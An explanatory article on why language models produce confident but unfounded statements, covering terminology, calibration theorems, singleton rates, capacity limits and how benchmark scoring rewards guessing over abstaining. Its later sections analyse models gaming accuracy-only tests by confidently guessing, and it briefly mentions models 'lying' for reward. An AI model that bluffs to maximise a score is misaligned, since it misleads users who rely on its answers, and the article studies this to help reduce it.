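# Plausible but Unfounded Output from Generative Models: Causes, Detection and Effects on Trust

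## What plausible but unfounded output is

Generative models are computer systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently even when no evidence supports what they write, and they sometimes present unsupported statements as fact. These statements are often false, but they can be true. Most researchers call them hallucinations, though some prefer the term confabulations.

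In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong; one correct answer is Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said "I don't know" or asked where the letters had come up. No word in Claude's answer begins with B, but the detail about the stock exchange makes it look like something from a reference book.

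### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It takes in everything so far, meaning the question plus whatever part of the answer already exists, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

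P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Suppose that after "PGGB stands for" a model gives the word "Perfect" a probability of 0.2 and the word "Production" 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) The software will pick "Perfect" four times as often as "Production". If it picks "Perfect", the model bases its later predictions on that choice and favours words that are likely to accompany it. The procedure never looks up what the letters stand for. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes it as a random walk through a network of words. Developers can change how strongly the software favours the most probable words, but no such setting makes it check whether the output is true.

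The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers have the model predict the next token across a huge body of text and adjust it each time to make the real continuation more likely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model has to approximate fluent language from examples, which for statistical reasons works far better for spelling than for one-off facts.

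In post-training, developers adjust the model again with example answers, human ratings or automatic scoring, so that it answers questions instead of continuing a text. They can use this stage to encourage accuracy and abstention, but they can also encourage other behaviour unintentionally. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, note that the model learns raters' preference for assertive answers along with their preference for helpful ones.

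Many chatbots use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, often by web search, and adds their text to the model's input. The model can then draw on these documents, but it still writes token by token, and the documents may be unreliable. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact.

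Generating text token by token did not by itself make the three confident expansions of PGGB inevitable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that hallucination is unavoidable because a language model must always produce an output, but "I don't know" is also an output. When Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to two OpenAI models that both write token by token, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of them and o4-mini gave no answer to 2.6%.

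### Truth, evidence and intent

Four things are easy to run together.

The simplest kind of plausible but unfounded output is a false statement. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, describes a prompt that asked an open-source model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday in day-month form, but only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but his birthday is in autumn.

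An unfounded statement may happen to be true. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and answers "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, as OpenAI notes. A correct guess is still unfounded, because the model had no basis for it.

An answer can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every statement in it is true. A student might ask how philosophers have understood the self and get an accurate account that covers only Descartes, Locke and Hume. The student could come away thinking that only European philosophers took up the question, unaware that Buddhist thinkers argued about it for centuries. Wachter and colleagues warn of answers like this, which draw on one school of thought, and give Western theories in philosophy as an example.

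To lie is to make a claim you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. Whether language models have the beliefs and intentions this requires is contested, but the PGGB answers were baseless either way. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* categorizes cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward separately, and puts the word in quotation marks. Some writers prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which means speech made without regard for whether it is true, but others dispute that it fits.

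A fact-checker who went through these examples sentence by sentence would reject the wrong birthdays and the claim about the brakes, but would pass the lucky birthday and the philosophy answer. A reader who checks the lucky birthday and finds it correct has a reason to trust the model's next date, even though the process that produces these dates is wrong 364 times in 365. The philosophy answer passes because its fault lies in what it omits. Wachter and colleagues list seven defects that make machine-written text what they call "careless speech", and four of them can occur in an answer without a false sentence: a one-sided choice of sources, missing context, missing signs of uncertainty and missing references.

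It is harder to test whether a model had evidence for a claim than to test whether the claim is true. Asking the same question repeatedly helps when the answers differ. At most one of the three birthdays could have been right, so even someone who didn't know the real date could tell that the model was guessing. Consistent answers prove much less, since a model can repeat a popular misconception every time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge, and that the best they can do is rephrase a question many times and see whether the right answer ever appears. Falsehoods are easy to count with an answer key, which is probably why most published figures count them and leave out lucky guesses.

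### "Hallucination", "confabulation" and "error"

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a sensory experience without an outside cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to using the term for language models because they have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. They argue that a model is making something up, which psychiatrists call confabulation. Patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, may confabulate by filling a gap in memory with a plausible but wrong detail. They don't intend to deceive, and according to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* they typically believe the memory is accurate.

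"Confabulation" describes the PGGB answers better, but it also implies a patient with beliefs, so it is not obviously the more neutral word. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that using it may seem to treat software as a person, but they think the added precision is worth the risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses the term "confabulation". The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among twelve risks and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. A footnote records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to non-human things. NIST's definition also covers output that contradicts what the system wrote earlier in the same exchange or departs from material the user supplied. If a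 model summarises a patient's notes and adds an allergy that the notes do not mention, the addition counts as confabulation, and on a literal reading it counts even if the patient has the allergy. When a question comes with no accompanying document, the only test left is whether the answer is false.

Researchers have since narrowed "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the software's random choices. Its main example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names a neighbouring one. Kim and colleagues reserve the term for a question the model gets wrong under every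 rephrasing and setting they try, without once expressing doubt, so their definition excludes the sotorasib error. If the first answer is wrong but another wording or setting produces the right one, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the way people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark will answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of scientific errors, applies "confabulation" to any fluent and plausible passage that contains subtle inaccuracies.

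The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. In earlier research on automatic summaries and similar tasks, it meant text that was unfaithful to a source document, whether or not the text was true. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had the word in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

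Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute by studying errors in general. They divide the set of all plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. A hallucination is then one kind of error, alongside misspellings and miscounted letters. This clean division lets them prove theorems about how often errors must occur, but it also counts a lucky guess as valid, and so doesn't distinguish it from knowledge.

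Each of these definitions suits the work it was written for. The broad sense of "hallucination" is the most useful for tracing what happens to an unfounded claim after a chatbot produces it. In this sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact and that is false or unsupported. The definition covers both the invented investment fund and the lucky birthday, but not a one-sided selection of true statements.

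### Why it is an epistemic risk

Ordinary software faults are usually obvious because the program crashes or prints nonsense. Hallucinations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations in Dentistry*, appear correct, and readers have little to help them tell hallucinations from the sound answers around them. Philosophers would call this risk epistemic because it concerns people's ability to form beliefs for good reasons, which someone can lose even while most of their beliefs remain true.

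Shao places hallucinations within the older study of misinformation, defined in the essay as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause. Disinformation is the deliberate kind. Shao argues that hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation because no mistaken or deceptive author is behind the particular falsehood, and remedies such as fact-checking or reminders to think about accuracy often assume that there is one. The essay borrows two terms from communication research, "supply" for how the statements come about and "demand" for how people interpret and react to them. The division is sensible, though Shao admits that the two overlap, since a vague question makes a bad answer more likely. The definition of misinformation has a familiar gap, because it leaves out lucky guesses, which are unfounded but don't contradict the evidence.

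Another entry in NIST's list, "information integrity", fills that gap by describing trustworthy information as information that separates fact from opinion and inference, acknowledges uncertainty and can be traced to its sources. A birthday that a model guesses correctly meets none of these criteria, even though it is true.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues coin the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation, and they argue that the harm does not depend on error rates. A search engine leaves users to judge the documents it returns, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer and the feeling of knowing without having weighed anything.

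This seems partly right. People have always taken most of what they know on trust from sources such as encyclopaedias and doctors, and nobody thinks a patient's belief is unjustified because the patient did not repeat the clinical trial. Relying on a source is reasonable if it is nearly always right and gives no answer otherwise, so error rates matter. But trusting doctors and encyclopaedias is reasonable in large part because doctors can lose their licences and encyclopaedias have editors and references. A reader looking at "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" has no such safeguards and can judge it only by the text itself.

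The damage can also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Wachter and colleagues distinguish the immediate harm to a person who is misinformed from a slower, collective harm to shared knowledge and to the habits of checking that maintain it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had already described a similar range of harms, from misinforming one person to a loss of shared trust in a community. If a hundred thousand students get the lopsided account of the self, no student can point to an injury, but the next generation of textbooks may be a little narrower. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of harm is difficult to measure, and the case for it rests more on reasoning than on data.

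A private mistake can become public through a chain of ordinary steps. A model produces a baseless statement, and a reader who does not catch it puts it into a court filing, a journal article or a web page. Search engines index the page, and developers collect it as training text. Suppose somebody compiling an online glossary copies in "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", a chatbot's unfounded expansion of "PGGB". The next chatbot with web search that is asked about PGGB can find the glossary and cite it, giving the same unfounded answer with a reference attached.

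## Why learning from text produces plausible falsehoods

Some false statements come from the training text. For example, a model that learned from a glossary with a wrong expansion of PGGB may repeat it. But Kalai and colleagues prove that even a model fitted to perfectly accurate text will make certain kinds of errors, and their proof indicates which kinds to expect.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of the argument for a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains. OpenAI's preprint of September 2025 extended the argument to cover questions and "I don't know" answers, and linked it to classification, the task of sorting things into categories. The *Nature* paper of 2026 builds on that link.

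Kalai and Vempala illustrate the problem with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts text well. But a program that writes such sentences from scratch will almost always be wrong, because it has no record of the lunch. A good predictor of text must still assign some probability to lunches that don't appear in its training data, since people keep writing about new ones. As a result, the same model sometimes invents lunches when it generates text.

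This is harder to prove than it sounds, because some models never err. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random passages from an accurate library. A perfect copy of the distribution of true text would also make no errors, but learning it would take an impossible amount of data. The proof has to show why ordinary pretraining doesn't produce any of these models.

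### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues use a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid. They show that if the model often misclassifies statements, it must also often generate errors.

Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that are errors, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. Let p be the distribution the training text comes from, where p(x) is the probability of drawing text x. The training text is assumed to be accurate, so p gives errors zero probability. Let p̂ ("p-hat") be the distribution the model has learned. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

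The judge faces a test called "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are real texts drawn from p, and the correct verdict on them is "valid". The other half are errors picked from E at random, each with the same chance. The judge looks up the probability that the model gives to each item. If it is above 1/|E|, the judge calls the item valid, and otherwise an error. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the errors shared all the probability equally. Let m be the share of items that the judge gets wrong. Then

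err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in real text.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. (We ignore "I don't know" answers for now.) There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

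The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

An error is accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so accepting it adds that amount to m. The model writes an accepted error with more than twice that probability, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to m.

**Rejecting a valid text.** Let b be the share of real text that falls at or below the threshold. Real text makes up half the test, so these rejections add b/2 to m. By the definition of δ, the model must place at least b − δ of its own probability at or below the threshold. Valid texts account for very little of this probability, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E| here. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors.

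Adding the two parts gives the bound. In other words, a model that can't distinguish unlikely truths from unlikely falsehoods assigns probability to both, and there are far more of the falsehoods.

The version with questions is nearly the same, but it replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers for any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays, this ratio is 2/364 if "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.

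The argument now depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over real text, which is high when the model gives little probability to what people actually wrote. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of real text, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Scaling their probabilities up a little would improve its predictions. The loss changes under this rescaling at a rate of exactly δ, so whenever δ isn't zero, a simple adjustment would still lower the loss.

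A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the full sense if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. The proof needs only that two totals agree at one threshold, which is a much weaker condition. Some evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated in the full sense. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after later training. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on an exam differs from calibration over freely written statements, which is often too hard to compute.

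### Facts that appear once

We can use the bound to make a forecast once we know how often the judge must fail. To work this out, Kalai and colleagues study what they call arbitrary facts, where the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the other answers. Birthdays are close to this, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help you guess another's.

If the training text never answers a question of this kind, training provides no information about the answer. The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement therefore treats the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the judge would accept 73 of the 365 dates. It then has an 80% chance of rejecting the true date, and on average it accepts 20% of the false ones. Since half the test items are true and half are false, it is wrong 50% of the time. If it accepted 300 dates, the two percentages would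 change but still average 50%. The judge therefore does no better than chance on unseen questions, so 2m is at least roughly the probability that an unseen question comes up.

Statisticians call that probability the missing mass. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

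Suppose a tiny training set mentions birthdays ten times: Albert Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local people once each, in their obituaries. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 2-in-10 chance that it concerns someone who appears nowhere in the other nine, because two of the ten mentions are one-offs. By the same reasoning, the next mention has roughly a 20% chance of concerning someone new.

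A calibrated model trained on these mentions would therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays of people not mentioned in its training data. It would get 364 out of 365 of those birthdays wrong, for an overall error rate of about 19.9%.

Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many other facts the text left out. The model need not get the two obituaries wrong, since it could memorise both perfectly.

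Kalai and colleagues call the share of one-offs the singleton rate, s. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. They prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/min|E꜀| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With only ten examples the term in N is far above 1 and the bound is empty, so the obituary example shows only where the estimate comes from. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the correction for wrong answers is about 0.5 percentage points and so is the term in N. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an error rate of at least 18.9%. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

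No general lower bound on the error rate could be much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. In the same example, its error rate is at most 20.0%.

This error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often they appear in the training text. Someone who asks mostly about celebrities will see fewer errors, and someone researching a family tree will probably see more.

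Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. If 30% of the texts about people's birthdays give the date as unknown, then for a person who never appears in the training text, a calibrated model will output "unknown" about 30% of the time and a made-up date the other 70%. The "unknown" entries reflect what the writers didn't know, which has little to do with which facts the model has learned.

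Kalai and Vempala's original bound has the same shape. They call a fact that appears once a "monofact", and in their simplest version, again with 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. They also show that the bound holds separately for different types of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain something that no other post mentions, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false, even if it rarely errs about capital cities.

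Kalai and Vempala doubt that a large enough collection of text would leave nothing out, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items still appears just once as the collection grows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about text, in which a few things are very common and a great many are rare. More text repeats old facts, but it also adds new ones, such as those in new obituaries.

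### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

The link to classification also helps explain why the same model can spell almost perfectly and still invent birthdays. Some categories are much easier for a classifier to learn than others, and Kalai and colleagues compare three cases.

Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. A model that has seen "greetings" thousands of times easily rejects "greatings", so m and the lower bound on errors are both close to zero.

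Counting letters also follows a simple rule, but many models represent words in a way that obscures individual letters. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. The word might reach the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. This method clearly helped, whereas more training examples might not have improved DeepSeek-V3's answers much.

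Trigram models, an older kind of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s, are a starker example. They predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it assigns the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases. Kalai and colleagues prove that any trigram model must get at least half of such cases wrong, however much text it is trained on.

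Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so neither a better representation nor more computing power will let it work out a birthday that is missing from the training text.

Real errors often have several causes. OpenAI's preprint also lists false statements in the training data, questions unlike anything in the training text, and problems that are too hard to compute, such as breaking a strong cipher. Its example of an unfamiliar question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because they have seen so few questions like it.

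### Why models invent references

Invented references to books and articles were among the first hallucinations to become notorious, but the singleton result doesn't explain them well. Scholars want people to find their work, so even an obscure paper tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, so the bound forces few errors.

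These errors don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but something else must be causing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity. A model may have far more parameters, the adjustable numbers in which it stores what it has learned, than there are articles in the world, but it has to use them for everything else as well. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue, and less reliable than a database built from the same text.

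Limited storage can produce invented titles. Suppose a librarian has 1,000 real titles but no room to write them down. She uses a fixed rule that assigns every conceivable title to one of 10,000 squares on a grid, and she marks the squares that belong to real titles. If she then accepts any title whose square is marked, she will accept every real title, but also roughly one in ten invented ones. A finer grid would let fewer invented titles through but take more space.

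*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) proves that, for random facts, a model with fixed memory minimises the loss studied by giving high confidence to all the facts and, unavoidably, the same confidence to some non-facts. Without more memory, the model can remove these false positives only by forgetting real facts or refusing to answer more often, and the last few are especially hard to remove. The paper adds that even a model with billions of parameters may have little memory to spare for any one family of facts.

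*The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes facts a model may get wrong because it never saw them from those it saw but stored too coarsely. Limited capacity also tends to favour common facts over rare ones, according to work reviewed in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026). A much-cited textbook would then survive compression better than a conference paper with four citations.

This is a plausible explanation for invented references, though Kalai and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. It suggests a different remedy from the one for birthdays. If the titles were in the training data, a system could look them up in a database built from that data alone, but it could not look up a birthday that the data never contained.

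### Experiments on small models

Nobody outside the large companies can count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training data. Miao and Kearns (2025) avoided this problem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training small models on data they controlled completely.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were film records with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A bigram model can produce a false record by combining parts of real ones, for example by following a director with the genre of one film and the year of another. Miao and Kearns varied how often the records repeated in samples of 10,000. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

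At the top end, a monofact rate of 100% came with a hallucination rate of only 50%. This does not break the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact rate. The rule of thumb that errors at least match the share of one-off facts holds only for well-calibrated models, and these were not well calibrated when most facts were one-offs.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (trained further) four existing language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, training sets with fewer one-off facts led to fewer hallucinations.

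The researchers also made calibration worse on purpose, because the theory allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less. They repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, hallucinations fell by about 40%. Its error rate on direct questions, such as a person's birthday, stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it would have kept falling slowly. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

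This is good evidence that the theory identifies factors that affect how often a model produces falsehoods, at least in small models and simple data, but it is weaker evidence for a practical remedy. The 40% drop was in text that the model wrote freely, and a model can improve on that measure by stating the repeated facts more often, without learning anyone else's birthday. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may come to favour the repeated facts.

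### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI's preprint argues that errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. It rejects the view, encouraged by theorems like these, that language models will always hallucinate. Its counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. The program looks up the chemical symbol for gold, calculates 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates.

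The birthday example shows why the bound doesn't force such a program to make errors. Suppose the training text always states a certain person's birthday, but the model always answers "I don't know". It puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in the text, which makes it a bad predictor of what people write, so δ is 1, its largest possible value. The judge still rejects the true date, so 2m is also 1. The two cancel out and the bound drops below zero, so no errors are required.

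An older argument that hallucination is inevitable doesn't involve calibration. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises theorems by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, who show that for any computable language model there is a computable set of right answers on which it will hallucinate. The idea resembles a trick from the theory of computation, in which one runs a program on a question, sees what it answers, and defines the right answer to be something else.

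This theorem is mathematically sound, but it has little bearing on a chatbot asked about birthdays. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work in this line defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model and the function that gives the right answers. On that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a right answer exists. The theorem also leaves open how often mismatches occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make their probability arbitrarily small, even if they never disappear from an infinite set of possible questions. The paper doesn't claim that anyone could collect that much data. It argues that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than computability.

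Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, raise a more serious challenge by asking whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements that do not appear in its training data. Since all the training data are true by assumption, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They also prove that a model that innovates at all will almost always hallucinate. If there are at most K facts in the world and |U| statements that the model has not seen, the probability that it hallucinates is at least 1 − K/|U|.

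They also give a lower bound on how much of a model's new output is false. If there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, then with 99% probability, at least 90% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. More training data doesn't change this as long as the innovation rate stays the same. Within this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training data avoids these falsehoods.

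Das and Srivastava tested the idea on small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But they counted a text as a hallucination if a human or a language model judged that it wasn't a review. This tests for garbled text rather than the well-written hallucinations that cause trouble.

The theorem depends heavily on an assumption it shares with Kalai and Vempala's, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts about birthdays and lunches but not for arithmetic, where a model can correctly write that 17 is less than 124,398 even if nobody has written it before. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and exclude them from their bound.

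The assumption may fail for science too. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that under the original assumptions a model has essentially no chance of discovering anything. Yet during their work, language models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make fairly likely but don't settle. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on them will produce, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. When they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, training sets with more facts that appear only once led to more correct new proposals.

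So banning new statements would be a poor remedy, because it would stop the arithmetic and the chemistry along with the invented birthdays. A useful model needs to recognize which answers it can work out and abstain on the rest. None of the theorems discussed here rules this out, and Kalai and Vempala thought it conceivable that language models could do it, partly because research had found internal signs that a model was about to hallucinate.

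The theorems also assume that the training text contains no errors, that the questions resemble it, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail, as they do in practice. However, Kalai and Vempala concede that the minimum error rate might be lower because real facts overlap. For example, a text that says where someone had lunch on Tuesday also implies that they have been to that restaurant.

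For chatbots, the most important assumption is calibration. People usually talk to models that have been trained further after pretraining, and this training can make a model abstain far more often than pretraining alone would. δ may then be large, in which case the singleton rate no longer sets a minimum. Whether developers train a model to abstain more depends on what they reward, and most of the tests they use give no credit for "I don't know".

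## How later training and scoring reward confident answers

If an exam doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, a student who doesn't know an answer should guess, because a guess might earn a point and a blank can't. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are usually in the same position, because most tests give a wrong answer the same zero as "I don't know".

Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people. If it abstains every time, it scores 0. If it guesses a date for each person, it will get about three right by luck and score about 3, with no penalty for the other 997. Any answer with some chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

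Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests from four public leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, language models grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, but a fair answer that contains hallucinations can get a 5 or 6, so even on this test a model may score higher by making something up.

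Developers use these scores to help choose training data, architectures and algorithms. If they train a model directly on a right-or-wrong score, the training favours guessing by the same arithmetic.

This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues don't show that any company released a model because it guessed more. Developers can also resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though a leaderboard sorted by accuracy would rank it below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, the test containing the 4,326 factual questions that GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer. SimpleQA asks for short facts, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. The older model answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly.

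### What a penalty for errors changes

Some exams discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L)

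The right-hand side is the threshold, t. With L = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, with L = 3 only above 75%, and with L = 9 only above 90%. The table gives the expected scores for answers with a 60% and an 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
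| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and zero for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to the L = 3 rule, with the scores rescaled.

A small penalty for errors would reverse the ranking of the two OpenAI models, with GPT-5-mini overtaking o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both.

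No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that examiners state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do.

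### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check to see how the scoring rule affects whether a developer would want to reduce hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it abstains. For example, it would abstain if the model gave two different birthdays for the same person.

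In February 2026 they ran the SimpleQA questions through four models then at or near the frontier, first without telling the models the scoring rule. Each error rate in the table is the model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1, so it may be off by a point from rounding.

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
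| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors, but it also lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, because some of the answers it withheld were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it for all four if each error took off a point. Under that scoring, the check would raise GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

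The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, GPT-5's accuracy was 0.50 without the check and 0.51 with it. The other three models also did better with the check at every penalty tested, including zero, so developers no longer had a reason to reject it on accuracy grounds.

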